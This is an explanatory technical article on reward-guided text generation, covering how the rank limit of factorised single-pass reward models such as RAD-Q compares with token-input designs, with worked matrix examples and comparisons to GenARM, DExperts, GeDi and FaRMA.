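# The rank limit of factorised reward models for guided text generation

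## Guiding a language model with a reward for each next token

Reward-guided decoding steers a language model while it generates text. A second network, the reward model, scores the words that could come next, and these scores shift the language model's probabilities without changing its weights. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes a reward model as a system that evaluates an output and returns a signal for some desired property, such as helpfulness, safety or correctness. Such signals are better known from training, where reinforcement learning from human feedback changes the language model's weights until its outputs score well.

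Guiding a language model with a separate reward model avoids the need to retrain it. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) points out that retraining a very large model is expensive, can make it worse on text unlike the new training data, and has to be repeated for the next model. One reward model can guide many language models. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this whole family of methods requires extra computation during generation. The amount depends on the reward model's design, and the common design that needs the least computation has a mathematical limit on the rewards it can represent. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens, 2024) calls this limit the rank bottleneck.

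### Tokens, hidden states and logits

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many experiments in this area, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Meta's Llama 2 has about 32,000.

Call the text so far the context, $x$. The network turns $x$, layer by layer, into a vector $h(x)$ of $d$ numbers, the hidden state. (There is a vector for every layer and every position in the text; the one that matters here comes from the last layer at the last position.) The length $d$ is the model's width, 768 for GPT-2 Small. The output layer holds a second vector of $d$ numbers for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, the token embedding $e(v)$. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results gives their inner product, which is the token's logit:

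$$z_{\text{LM}}(v|x) = \langle h(x), e(v)\rangle .$$

A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p(v|x) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{LM}}(v|x)}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_{\text{LM}}(u|x)}} .$$

The program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the context and starts again. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities, because the extra factor cancels. Adding a number $c$ to only one logit multiplies that token's odds against every other token by $e^c$.

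### Adding the reward to the logits

Guided decoding inserts one step between the logits and the softmax. Write $r(v|x)$ for the reward of adding token $v$ to context $x$. The new logits are

$$z(v|x) = \begin{cases} z_{\text{LM}}(v|x) + \beta\, r(v|x) & \text{if } v \text{ is among the } k \text{ most likely tokens,}\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the steering. Tokens with a logit of minus infinity have zero probability, and the remaining $k$ are the candidate tokens.

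If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, rewards 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and $\beta = 2$, the first probability is multiplied by $e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$ and the other two by $e^{1.6} \approx 4.95$. After renormalising, the probabilities are about 0.31, 0.52 and 0.17. The second token is now more likely than the first. The third gained by the same factor as the second but remains the least likely, because the language model's original probabilities still affect the result. Only differences in reward matter, so rewards of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7 would give the same probabilities.

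Deng and Raffel mostly worked with 20 or 50 candidates, and used $\beta$ from 10 to 300 when steering GPT-2 away from toxic text. These values of $\beta$ are much larger than the 2 in the example, but their rewards lie between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 100$, a gap of 0.01 between two candidates already multiplies the odds by 2.7.

Considering only $k$ candidates excludes tokens that the language model rates as very unlikely, whatever their reward, and limits the number of rewards to compute. The method also needs only the top few logits, which some commercial interfaces supply. In *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization*, Han, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) steered GPT-3.5 using only its top five logits. Their general method gives each remaining token the average score of the candidates, so it can still be chosen.

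*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason for multiplying probabilities by an exponential of the reward. Suppose the aim at each token is to maximise expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the frozen model's distribution, where the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The only optimal distribution is then proportional to the frozen model's distribution times $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the expected final reward after adding the token and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off, as $\beta$ does above. The theorem covers the whole vocabulary and assumes the true expected reward, but in practice decoding considers only $k$ candidate tokens and uses a learned estimate of the reward.

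### How RAD learns from labelled texts

Deng and Raffel's method, reward-augmented decoding (RAD), estimates the reward with a modified GPT-2 Small, whose output layer is replaced by one that produces a single number. The model is then trained on texts with labels between 0 and 1. The training texts were two million human-rated online comments for toxicity, and millions of product and film reviews for sentiment.

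A label belongs to a finished text, whereas guided decoding needs scores for unfinished ones. RAD bridges the gap by training the model to predict the final label from every prefix of the text. Let a text have $l$ tokens and label $y$, and let $r_t$ be the prediction after the first $t$ tokens. The loss for that text is

$$L = \frac{1}{S_l}\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - y)^2, \qquad S_l = \frac{l(l+1)}{2}.$$

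The factor $t$ gives later prefixes more weight, and dividing by $S_l$ makes the weights sum to 1. The prefixes of a four-token text have weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Giving early prefixes less weight seems sensible, since the first word of a comment is weak evidence about the whole.

The same prefix often begins several texts with different labels. Suppose that "The film was" opens a four-token review with label 1 and a nine-token review with label 0 (counting each word as one token). The network receives the same input both times and can return only one number, $r$. Collect every term of the training loss that involves this prefix, with weights $\lambda_i$ and labels $y_i$. Training has to minimise

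$$\sum_i \lambda_i (r - y_i)^2 .$$

The derivative is $2\sum_i \lambda_i (r - y_i)$, which is zero at

$$r^* = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i y_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i},$$

and the second derivative is positive, so this is the minimum. The best prediction is the weighted average of the labels. In the example the weights are 3/10 and 3/45, and $r^*$ comes out at 9/11, about 0.82. A plain average would be 0.5. The short review dominates because three words make up most of it.

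Troshin and colleagues use this result to replace all conflicting labels for a prefix with their weighted average, which leaves the best fit unchanged. Some squared error remains on such prefixes however flexible the network is, because their labels disagree. This error is the same for every reward model design, so it is unrelated to the rank limit.

### Two designs and what they cost

Deng and Raffel's original RAD is a token-input model. To score a candidate $v$, it processes the context with $v$ appended and returns one number, so with $k$ candidates it must process $k$ different texts at every step. Troshin and colleagues call this version RAD-V.

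A naive implementation processes the whole context again for each of the $k$ candidate tokens, so the computation needed to generate $m$ tokens grows as $km^2$. Deng and Raffel reduce this to $km$ by using a network in which each position depends only on itself and earlier positions. Adding a token doesn't change the earlier activations, so the program can store them and process only the new token. Generating 20 tokens from an empty prompt, with 20 candidates at each step, requires processing 400 tokens with storage, compared with 4,200 without it. The stored activations take up memory, and copying them for each candidate slows generation somewhat.

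A single-pass model reads the context once, without any candidate attached, and scores all possible next tokens at its output layer, much as a language model produces its logits. Troshin and colleagues' single-pass model, RAD-Q (ARM in earlier versions of their paper), computes each score by adding a baseline for the context to a term computed from $h(x)$ and $e(v)$. It processes one token per step whatever the value of $k$, so it processes 20 tokens in the example above, instead of 400.

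The single-pass design is worthwhile when the reward model is not tiny compared with the language model, or when $k$ is large. Deng and Raffel estimate that a GPT-2 Small reward model needs about 0.17 billion arithmetic operations per token, so scoring 20 candidates takes 3.4 billion. GPT-2 Large, the model they were steering, needs only 1.42 billion, so guided generation takes 3.4 times as much computation as unguided generation. A single-pass reward model the size of GPT-2 Small would reduce this to about 1.12 times. When the language model is LLaMA 65B, which needs roughly 129 billion operations per token, scoring all 20 candidates adds only about 3%, so the single-pass design would save little.

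Other groups have also used this design. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model on pairs of better and worse responses and makes each token's reward a log probability, so each new token needs only one pass through the reward model and one through the language model. Some of the methods it is compared against generate a complete response for every candidate token in order to score it. *SyRuP* (Kim, Kang and Kim, 2026) is designed to make models follow their system prompts more closely. It computes a vector from the system prompt and the text so far, takes the inner product of that vector with each candidate token's embedding, and uses the result to help re-rank the top candidates of frozen Qwen and Llama models.

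### Why both designs have the same target

The V and Q in RAD-V and RAD-Q come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that act to collect reward. $V(s)$ is the reward an agent can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the reward it can expect if it first takes action $a$ in state $s$. In general, the two are quite different. For example, a robot that tries to step forward on a slippery floor might end up in any of several places, so $Q(s, \text{step})$ averages $V$ over all of them.

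Text generation has no slippery floor. In the usual formulation, which *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets out, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is simply the two joined together. All reward arrives at the end of the text. So there is nothing to average over, and

$$Q(s,a) = V(s \oplus a),$$

where $\oplus$ means attaching the token to the text. Han and colleagues rely on this equation to learn $V$ in place of $Q$. It also survives a change in the definition of value. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, subtract a penalty for departing from the frozen model, and their general formula sets $Q(s,a)$ equal to the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. With one possible next state and no reward along the way, only $V(s \oplus a)$ remains.

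RAD departs from the usual definition of $V$, which Mudgal and colleagues give as the expected final reward when the frozen language model finishes the text. RAD instead averages over labelled texts that people wrote, so its scores reflect how a commenter would probably have continued, which may differ from what GPT-2 would do. This affects both RAD-V and RAD-Q when they train on the same labels. A token-input model learns the right-hand side of the equation and a single-pass model learns the left-hand side, but perfect versions of both would return the same scores.

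### The reward matrix and its rank

Those numbers fit in a table. The reward matrix $R$ has one row for each context and one column for each token in the vocabulary, and the entry $R[x,v]$ is the reward of adding $v$ to $x$. A single-pass model produces a whole row at once, while a token-input model fills in one entry at a time. Here is a small reward matrix with invented values, where a high reward means that the text is likely to end up favourable to the film:

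| Context | great | fine | dull | awful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The film was not | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| She asked if the film was | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rank of a matrix is the size of its largest set of linearly independent rows, meaning rows of which none is a sum of multiples of the others. The first two rows are independent because no single factor turns row 1 into row 2. The factor would have to be 1/9 in the first column and 3/7 in the second. The third row is half of row 1 plus half of row 2, so it does not increase the rank. In the "great" column, for example, $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$, and the other columns work the same way. The matrix therefore has rank 2.

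The number of independent columns always equals the number of independent rows. Here "dull" is three times "fine" minus twice "great" ($2.1 - 1.8 = 0.3$ in the first row, $0.9 - 0.2 = 0.7$ in the second, $1.5 - 1.0 = 0.5$ in the third), and "awful" is four times "fine" minus three times "great", so only two columns are independent.

A rank of 2 means that two numbers per context are enough to recover the table. These numbers are the weights for mixing rows 1 and 2, which are (1, 0) for the first context, (0, 1) for the second and (½, ½) for the third. If only the reward for "awful" in the third row changes, from 0.5 to 0.2, the rank rises to 3, the most that a table with three rows can have, and two numbers per context no longer suffice. The "great" and "fine" columns still require an equal mix of rows 1 and 2, but an equal mix gives 0.5 under "awful", not 0.2.

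For GPT-2, the reward matrix has 50,257 columns and far more rows, one for each possible context, so its rank could in principle be as high as 50,257. A token-input model runs each candidate token through all its layers, together with the context, to compute a reward. A single-pass model needs less computation, but one of GPT-2 Small's size has to produce all 50,257 rewards in a row of the matrix from one hidden state of 768 numbers.

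## The factorised reward model and its rank limit

RAD-Q fills that whole row with a few multiplications. Troshin and colleagues define its score for adding token $v$ to context $x$ as

$$\hat r(v|x) = \langle h(x), w\rangle + \langle h(x), W e(v)\rangle ,$$

where the hat marks the model's estimate of the reward. The first inner product is the baseline. The second is the token term, which moves the score up or down for a particular token. Training adjusts $w$ (a vector of $d$ numbers), $W$ (a $d \times d$ matrix) and the layers that compute $h(x)$. At GPT-2 Small's width of 768, $w$ and $W$ together contain 590,592 numbers.

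Both terms are linear in $h(x)$, which causes the rank limit but also makes them quick to compute. The program can multiply $h(x)$ by $W$ once, to get $g(x) = W^\top h(x)$, and then needs only the inner product of $g(x)$ and $e(v)$ for each token. For 20 candidates this takes about 600,000 multiplications, under 1% of the computation needed to run GPT-2 Small.

### Why the rank cannot exceed the width

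Write $|V|$ for the number of tokens in the vocabulary and take any $N$ contexts. Let $H$ be the $N \times d$ matrix whose rows are the hidden states, let $E$ be the $d \times |V|$ matrix whose columns are the token embeddings, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of $|V|$ ones. The model's reward matrix is then

$$\hat R = H w \mathbf 1^\top + H W E = H(w\mathbf 1^\top + WE) = HA .$$

The matrix $w\mathbf 1^\top$ has a copy of $w$ in each of its $|V|$ columns, so it has the same shape as $WE$. (The paper's text gives $\mathbf 1$ only $d$ entries, in which case the shapes would not match. It also puts GPT-2 Small's width at 764; the correct figure is 768.)

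$A$ has only $d$ rows. Calling them $A_1, \dots, A_d$, and the entries of the hidden state $h_1(x), \dots, h_d(x)$, the row of rewards for context $x$ is

$$\hat R[x,\cdot] = h_1(x)A_1 + h_2(x)A_2 + \dots + h_d(x)A_d .$$

Each context's row of $\hat R$ is a weighted sum of the same $d$ rows, so the rank of $\hat R$ is at most $d$. A deeper network or longer training changes the weights in the sum, but each context still has only $d$ weights.

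The table of film rewards from the previous section has rank 2, so a model with $d = 2$ should be able to reproduce it. One way to do so uses the embeddings (1, 1) for "great", (1, 0) for "fine", (0, 1) for "dull" and (0, 0) for "awful". Let the hidden states of the three contexts be the mixing weights found there, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), and set

$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 \\ -0.6 & -0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = w\mathbf 1^\top + WE = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.7 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.7 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

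The rows of $A$ are the first two rows of the table, and the third context mixes them equally, as before.

A matrix has rank $d$ or less exactly when it is the product of an $N \times d$ matrix and a $d \times |V|$ matrix. So if training could produce any hidden states and any embeddings, the model could reproduce every reward matrix of rank $d$ or less, but none of higher rank.

In the toxicity experiments, Troshin and colleagues train seven predictions ("insult", "threat" and so on), each with its own $w$ and $W$, from the same hidden state of $d$ numbers. Placed side by side, the seven reward matrices equal $H$ times a single matrix with 351,799 columns, so their combined rank is still at most 768. They decode with only the general toxicity score, but during training the other six predictions share the hidden state's limited capacity with it.

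### The argument that some rewards are out of reach

The rank bound leads to a practical objection to single-pass models, which has seven steps:

1. The desired rewards form a matrix $R$, with one row per context and one column per token.
2. A single-pass model with a linear output layer can produce only matrices of the form $HA$, where $H$ has $d$ columns.
3. Every such matrix has rank at most $d$.
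4. $R$ has rank greater than $d$.
5. So no setting of the model's weights reproduces $R$, and at least one reward is wrong.
6. A reward model that gets some of $R$ wrong steers generation worse than one that reproduces it.
7. So a single-pass model steers worse than a token-input model that reproduces $R$.

Troshin and colleagues make the argument explicitly up to step 5. Anyone who treats the limit as a practical reason to avoid single-pass models also tacitly assumes step 6, which doesn't follow from the algebra. Lowering one reward in the film table from 0.5 to 0.499 raises the rank from 2 to 3, just as lowering it to 0.2 does, but even at $\beta = 100$, an error of 0.001 changes a token's odds by only about 10%. Whether step 4 is true depends on the task, specifically on how much a word's effect varies from one context to another.

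The objection doesn't apply to token-input models. The final layer of Deng and Raffel's model also takes a hidden state of 768 numbers, but this hidden state is different for each entry of the table because the network processes the context and the candidate token together. Its scores therefore don't split into a factor for the context and a factor for the token.

The argument comes from a paper on language models, *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017), which considers the matrix of true log probabilities, with one row per context and one column per token. A language model's logits are also a product of hidden states and embeddings, so they too have rank at most $d$. They don't have to equal the true log probabilities, because adding a constant to a row of logits doesn't change the softmax output. But Yang and colleagues prove that adding such constants changes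 the rank by at most 1. So if $d$ is smaller than the rank of the log-probability matrix minus 1, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context. This holds even with infinitely many contexts, since the problem already arises in a finite subset of them.

Yang and colleagues offer the counterpart of step 4 for language as a hypothesis. The word "north" often precedes "Korea" in an article on international politics but rarely in a textbook on US domestic history, and they expect many such dependencies to produce a high rank. They also find it implausible that a few hundred basic meanings could generate all others by weighted averaging and negation. They concede that a rigorous proof would be difficult, because nobody has access to the true distribution. They tested the counterpart of step 6 directly, and a model without the rank limit predicted text better on several benchmarks.

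The linear output layer is still standard. In *MultiHashFormer*, Xue, Yamaguchi and Aletras (2026) use one in all their conventional comparison models, which range from 100 million to 3 billion parameters.

### What the baseline contributes

The baseline does not affect the next-token probabilities, because it shifts every candidate's logit by the same amount, which cancels in the softmax. One could therefore delete $w$ after training without changing these probabilities.

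The baseline also doesn't raise the rank limit, because it uses the same hidden state as the token term. It changes the entries of $A$ but adds no rows. If a separate network computed the baseline, the limit would be $d + 1$, but the extra rank wouldn't help with steering, because that part of the score cancels.

The cancellation slightly weakens the impossibility argument, because a model can steer perfectly if it matches $R$ up to a constant for each context. Subtracting 0.5 from every entry of the film table leaves (0.4, 0.2, −0.2, −0.4) in the first row, the same numbers with opposite signs in the second, and zeros in the third. The resulting table has rank 1, so steering takes only one number per context instead of the two needed to reproduce the rewards. By Yang and colleagues' theorem, the required rank can never fall by more than 1 in this way, which hardly matters at a width of 768.

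The baseline is useful in training because the squared loss compares the whole score with a label between 0 and 1. If texts that begin one way have an average label of 0.8 and texts that begin another way average 0.1, their scores must differ accordingly, even though this difference does not affect which token is chosen next. Without a baseline, the token term would also have to fit these averages.

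Splitting a score in this way is an older idea from reinforcement learning. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) built game-playing networks that estimate the value of a situation and the advantage of each action separately, then add the two. They trace the separation to work by Baird in 1993. In the driving game Enduro, for example, steering left or right matters only when a collision is near, but estimating the situation's value well always matters. They tested the design in a simple maze where they could compute the exact values. With five actions, it learned about as fast as an ordinary network. When they added actions that did nothing, for a total of 10 or 20, it learned faster than the ordinary network because many similar actions shared one estimate.

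The same problem is more extreme in text generation. There are 50,257 possible actions, and most contexts in the training data appear with only one next token. Training on that token's label also adjusts the baseline, which all the other tokens share.

The totals alone don't determine the value and advantage, because adding 1 to the value of a situation and subtracting 1 from the advantage of every action leaves all the totals unchanged. Wang and colleagues found that simply adding the parts worked poorly, and they subtract the average advantage to make the split unique. Troshin and colleagues instead draw a random token from the vocabulary at each position in a training text and add the square of its token term to the loss as a penalty. This pushes the predicted rewards of tokens with little training data towards the baseline. If the penalty were strong enough to make every token term zero,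 the reward matrix would be $Hw\mathbf 1^\top$, which has rank 1, and the language model would generate as if there were no reward model.

Troshin and colleagues also removed these parts from a RAD-Q model trained to imitate RAD-V's toxicity scores. Without the penalty, and then without the baseline as well, the model still reduced toxicity about as much, but the text was slightly less fluent, as measured by its perplexity under a larger language model. So the baseline seems to help, but the model works without it.

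### Preferences depend on embedding differences

Since the baseline cancels, steering depends only on differences between scores. For two tokens $v$ and $v'$,

$$\hat r(v|x) - \hat r(v'|x) = \langle h(x), W(e(v) - e(v'))\rangle .$$

This formula depends on the two embeddings only through their difference. Tokens with identical embeddings always get identical rewards, and tokens with nearly identical embeddings get nearly identical rewards unless $W^\top h(x)$ is very large. This is often useful. If one insult appears many times in the training texts and a similar one never appears, a model that gives both about the same score is probably right.

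It also links the reward gaps of word pairs that may have little in common. In the film example, the embeddings of "great" and "dull" differ by (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0), and those of "fine" and "awful" differ by (1, 0) − (0, 0) = (1, 0). The reward gap between "great" and "dull" must therefore equal the gap between "fine" and "awful" in every context, whatever $h(x)$, $w$ and $W$ are. The film table satisfies this condition, since both gaps are 0.6 in the first row, −0.6 in the second and 0 in the third.

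If the reward for "awful" after "She asked if the film was" drops from 0.5 to 0.2 and the other three words stay at 0.5, the gap between "great" and "dull" is still 0, but the gap between "fine" and "awful" is 0.3. The closest scores that satisfy the condition, by squared error, are 0.575 for "great", 0.425 for "fine" and "dull", and 0.275 for "awful". Each score differs from its target by only 0.075, but "great" now scores 0.15 higher than "fine", even though their target rewards are equal. At $\beta = 10$, this difference multiplies the odds of "great" against "fine" by about 4.5.

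The conflict affects a decoding step only if all four words are among the candidates. If "awful" is not a candidate, for instance, the model can easily give the other three equal scores.

### Frozen embeddings make the limit tighter

The example so far has kept the embeddings fixed and let only the other parts of the model change. Troshin and colleagues train RAD-Q the same way. They freeze the token embeddings that GPT-2 learned as a language model and fine-tune the rest of the network, hoping that the reward model will generalise better to tokens missing from its training texts. $W$ can stretch or rotate the whole set of embeddings, but it cannot move one token's embedding independently of the rest.

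With frozen embeddings, every row of the reward matrix has the form

$$\hat R[x,\cdot] = b(x)\,\mathbf 1^\top + g(x)^\top E ,$$

where $b(x)$ is the baseline. Each row is a mix of a row of ones and the 768 rows of $E$, all of which exist before reward training begins. The rank can still reach 768, but the rows can no longer point in any direction that happens to suit the reward.

One can count the restrictions. Suppose a list of coefficients $n_v$, one per token, satisfies

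$$\sum_v n_v = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_v n_v\, e(v) = 0 .$$

Then $\sum_v n_v \hat r(v|x) = 0$ in every context, because the baseline drops out through the first condition and the token terms through the second. In the film example, the coefficients 1, −1, −1 and 1 for "great", "fine", "dull" and "awful" meet both conditions. For GPT-2 Small, the conditions amount to 769 linear equations in 50,257 unknowns, so they have at least

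$$50{,}257 - 769 = 49{,}488$$

independent solutions. Each solution is a linear relation among token scores that holds in all contexts and that no amount of reward training can break.

A model with trainable embeddings also has at least 49,489 such relations, because its matrix $A$ has only 768 rows, but reward training can fit them to the task. With frozen embeddings, 49,488 of the relations come from GPT-2's training as a language model.

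As a result, a low rank no longer guarantees that RAD-Q can represent a reward. Take the simplest kind of reward, a list with one score per token that applies in every context. All rows of its matrix are identical, so the rank is 1. A model with trainable embeddings could store such a list at a width of 1. RAD-Q has to find a number $b$ and a vector $g$ such that

$$s(v) = b + \langle g, e(v)\rangle$$

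for every token, where $s(v)$ is the listed score. That is 50,257 equations with 769 unknowns, and for an arbitrary list they have no solution.

A good test case is a list of 20 forbidden words, which gives 50,237 tokens the same score and the other 20 a lower one. A linear function of the embedding that takes the same value on 50,237 tokens takes that value everywhere, unless the embeddings of those tokens all lie in one 767-dimensional hyperplane. So RAD-Q cannot represent the list exactly. It can lower the 20 scores only by changing some of the others too.

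How well the factorised model can approximate a list of scores depends on what the embeddings encode. If the scores were random and unrelated to the embeddings, the best fit would explain only about 1.5% of their variance (roughly 768/50,256). The fit should be much better for real rewards, because words with related meanings tend to have related embeddings, and the embeddings may already contain a direction that separates insults from ordinary words.

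### The limits of related reward models

Other single-pass methods compute their scores a little differently, and their limits differ accordingly.

GenARM's log-probability rewards come from a model with the architecture of an ordinary language model. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, about how to deal with people who disagree with you, "respect" and "kind" receive high rewards and "ignore" and "cruel" low ones. The reward has the form

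$$\log \pi_r(v|x) = \langle h(x), e(v)\rangle - \log Z(x), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_u e^{\langle h(x), e(u)\rangle} .$$

The inner products form a matrix of rank at most $d$. Subtracting $\log Z(x)$ shifts each row by its own constant, which can raise the rank by 1, to at most $d+1$. Like RAD-Q's baseline, this constant cancels in the softmax, so GenARM can steer generation no more flexibly than a model of rank $d$.

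DExperts, which Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, introduced, uses two models. They fine-tune one copy of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million non-toxic comments (the expert) and another on about 160,000 toxic ones (the anti-expert). The expert's logits minus the anti-expert's serve as the reward. Using plus and minus signs for the two models,

$$\hat R = H^+E^+ - H^-E^- = \begin{pmatrix} H^+ & H^- \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} E^+ \\ -E^- \end{pmatrix}.$$

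The combined left-hand matrix has $2d$ columns, so the rank can be as high as $2d$, or 1,536 for two copies of GPT-2 Small. If the two models shared an output layer, the difference would simplify to $(H^+ - H^-)E$ and the limit would be $d$. The real case is probably closer to this than the $2d$ limit suggests, because both copies start from the same embeddings. If fine-tuning changes these only a little, the part of the difference beyond rank $d$ will be small.

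Liu and colleagues tried experts and anti-experts of three sizes, which gives a rough idea of whether a higher limit helps. The limit is 1,536 with GPT-2 Small, 2,048 with Medium and 2,560 with Large. They measured toxicity by generating 25 continuations of each prompt, taking the toxicity score of the worst one and averaging over prompts. The result was 0.302 with the small models, 0.307 with the medium ones and 0.314 with the large ones, compared with 0.527 for unguided GPT-2. When they steered negative prompts towards positive text, the share of positive continuations rose with model size, from 31.6% to 36.4%. Larger models also have more layers and parameters, so both trends are weak evidence about the effect of rank.

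GeDi, by Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, runs a single model twice on the same text, once with a code for the desired attribute in front and once with a code for the undesired one. Bayes' rule then turns the two sets of probabilities into the probability that the text with token $v$ added has the desired attribute. Call the two hidden states $h_+(x)$ and $h_-(x)$. The log odds of the desired attribute are

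$$\ell(v|x) = q(x) + s(x)\,\langle h_+(x) - h_-(x), e(v)\rangle ,$$

where $s(x)$ is a scale that depends on the length of the text, and $q(x)$ collects everything that is the same for all next tokens, including the evidence from the text so far. The matrix of log odds therefore has rank at most $d + 1$. For GPT-2 Medium, the model in Krause and colleagues' experiments, that is 1,025.

This limit doesn't apply to the final reward. GeDi adds a multiple of $\log \sigma(\ell)$ to the language model's logits, where $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ converts log odds into a probability. Applying a nonlinear function to each entry of a matrix can raise its rank, and the part common to all tokens, $q(x)$, no longer cancels. For example, if one token adds 1 to the log odds and another subtracts 1, their values of $\log\sigma(\ell)$ differ by 1 when $q(x) = 0$. They differ by only 0.016 when the text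 so far is clearly acceptable, with $q(x) = 5$, and by 1.98 when it is clearly unacceptable, with $q(x) = -5$. GeDi therefore steers most strongly when the text so far is unacceptable, which RAD-Q can do only by changing its token terms. GeDi still ranks the tokens in the same order as their log odds, because $\log\sigma(\ell)$ always increases with $\ell$.

FaRMA, which Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) present in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, is the simplest of these designs. It has the same architecture as a language model and uses the output for each vocabulary token directly as that token's score, with no separate baseline or conversion to probabilities. With the usual linear output layer, the rank limit is $d$, which is 2,048 for the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model they trained to score summaries.

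What sets FaRMA apart is its training. Besides learning from pairs of better and worse responses, the model learns to give each unfinished text the score of its best continuation:

$$V(x \oplus v) = \max_u V(x \oplus v \oplus u).$$

A token-input model would have to run once per vocabulary token to find this maximum, whereas FaRMA finds it in a single row. On the summarisation task, FaRMA reached an average reward of 2.05 on 100 test examples in 5 minutes. Three methods that score candidates one at a time reached between 1.15 and 1.56 and took about half an hour. FaRMA scored highest despite its rank limit, so rank can't have been the deciding factor. But the methods also differ in their training, so the result doesn't show that the limit is harmless.

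### The dispute over full expressiveness

According to a theorem by Xu and colleagues, GenARM's form of reward can steer a frozen language model to any distribution that a conventional reward model could produce under the usual penalty for departing from the original model. Conventional reward models score only complete responses.

The reasoning behind such a result is short. Take any reward $\rho(y)$ for complete responses $y$ to a given prompt, and turn it into a probability distribution over responses:

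$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{\rho(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} e^{\rho(y')} .$$

Like any distribution over texts, this one is a product of next-token probabilities, each conditioned on the text before it. The logs of these probabilities, used as token rewards, add up to $\rho(y) - \log Z$. Since $\log Z$ is the same for every response to the prompt, this sum ranks and weights responses exactly as $\rho$ does.

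Troshin and colleagues accept the result but say it assumes a universal approximator for the logits, meaning a model that can match any function to any desired accuracy. The breakdown into tokens shows that suitable next-token probabilities exist, but not that a network with a linear output layer can produce them. The logarithms of these probabilities form a matrix with one row per context, and if its rank is too high, Yang and colleagues' theorem rules out an exact match.

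Both sides are right, but they differ on which part of the model they treat as unlimited. A large enough network may well approximate any function from contexts to hidden states, as Yang and colleagues grant in their proof. The limit remains because it comes from the step that turns the hidden state into scores. To guarantee that it could steer by any reward over GPT-2's vocabulary, a single-pass model would need trainable embeddings and a width of 50,256, one less than the number of tokens.

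Rashid and colleagues make a similar assumption when they prove that FaRMA never scores the beginning of a best possible response below the beginning of any other response, given unlimited training data and a "sufficiently expressive representation" of the scores. The proof requires the condition on best continuations to hold exactly in every context. Whether a linear output layer of width 2,048 can satisfy that condition depends on the rank of the scores it requires.

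## What kinds of context dependence need a high rank

Rewards can be different in every context and still have a low rank. Suppose that the reward for token $v$ after context $x$ is $g(x)s(v)$, where $s$ is a fixed list of token scores and $g(x)$ is a different number for every context. No two rows of the reward matrix are the same, but every row is a multiple of $s$, so the rank is 1. The usual reason for expecting rewards to have a high rank, that language depends heavily on context, is therefore not enough. *HistAlign* (2023), a paper on giving language models a memory of recent words, uses the simplest form of this reasoning when it argues that the rank of the log-probability matrix should ideally be as large as the vocabulary because every context is unique.

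As in the film table, the rank is the smallest number of fixed lists of token scores whose weighted sums can produce every context's rewards. It doesn't measure how much or how often rewards change between contexts.

### Six small reward matrices

Each matrix below has four contexts (rows) and four tokens (columns).

$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&2&1&0\\3&2&1&0\\3&2&1&0\\3&2&1&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{token scores: rank 1}}
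\qquad
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}3&2&1&0\\4&3&2&1\\5&4&3&2\\6&5&4&3\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{level + token score: rank 2}}
\qquad
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1&-1&-1\\-1&-1&1&1\\-1&-1&1&1\\1&1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{sign flip: rank 1}}
$$

$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{two topics: rank 2}}
\qquad
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{one permitted token: rank 4}}
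\qquad
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{parity: rank 4}}
$$

The same rules work at any size. For the last two, $n$ is the number of contexts and also the number of tokens.

| Rule | Rank | A text task it could stand for |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed score for each token | 1 | Avoid a list of forbidden words |
| A level for the context plus a token score | 2 | Predict a review's rating, if each word adds the same amount everywhere |
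| Token scores that all change sign with the context | 1 | Prefer formal words in letters and informal ones in chats |
| One list of scores for each of $K$ topics | at most $K$ | Keep to the vocabulary of the school subject at hand |
| One permitted token per context | $n$ | Name the capital of each of $n$ countries |
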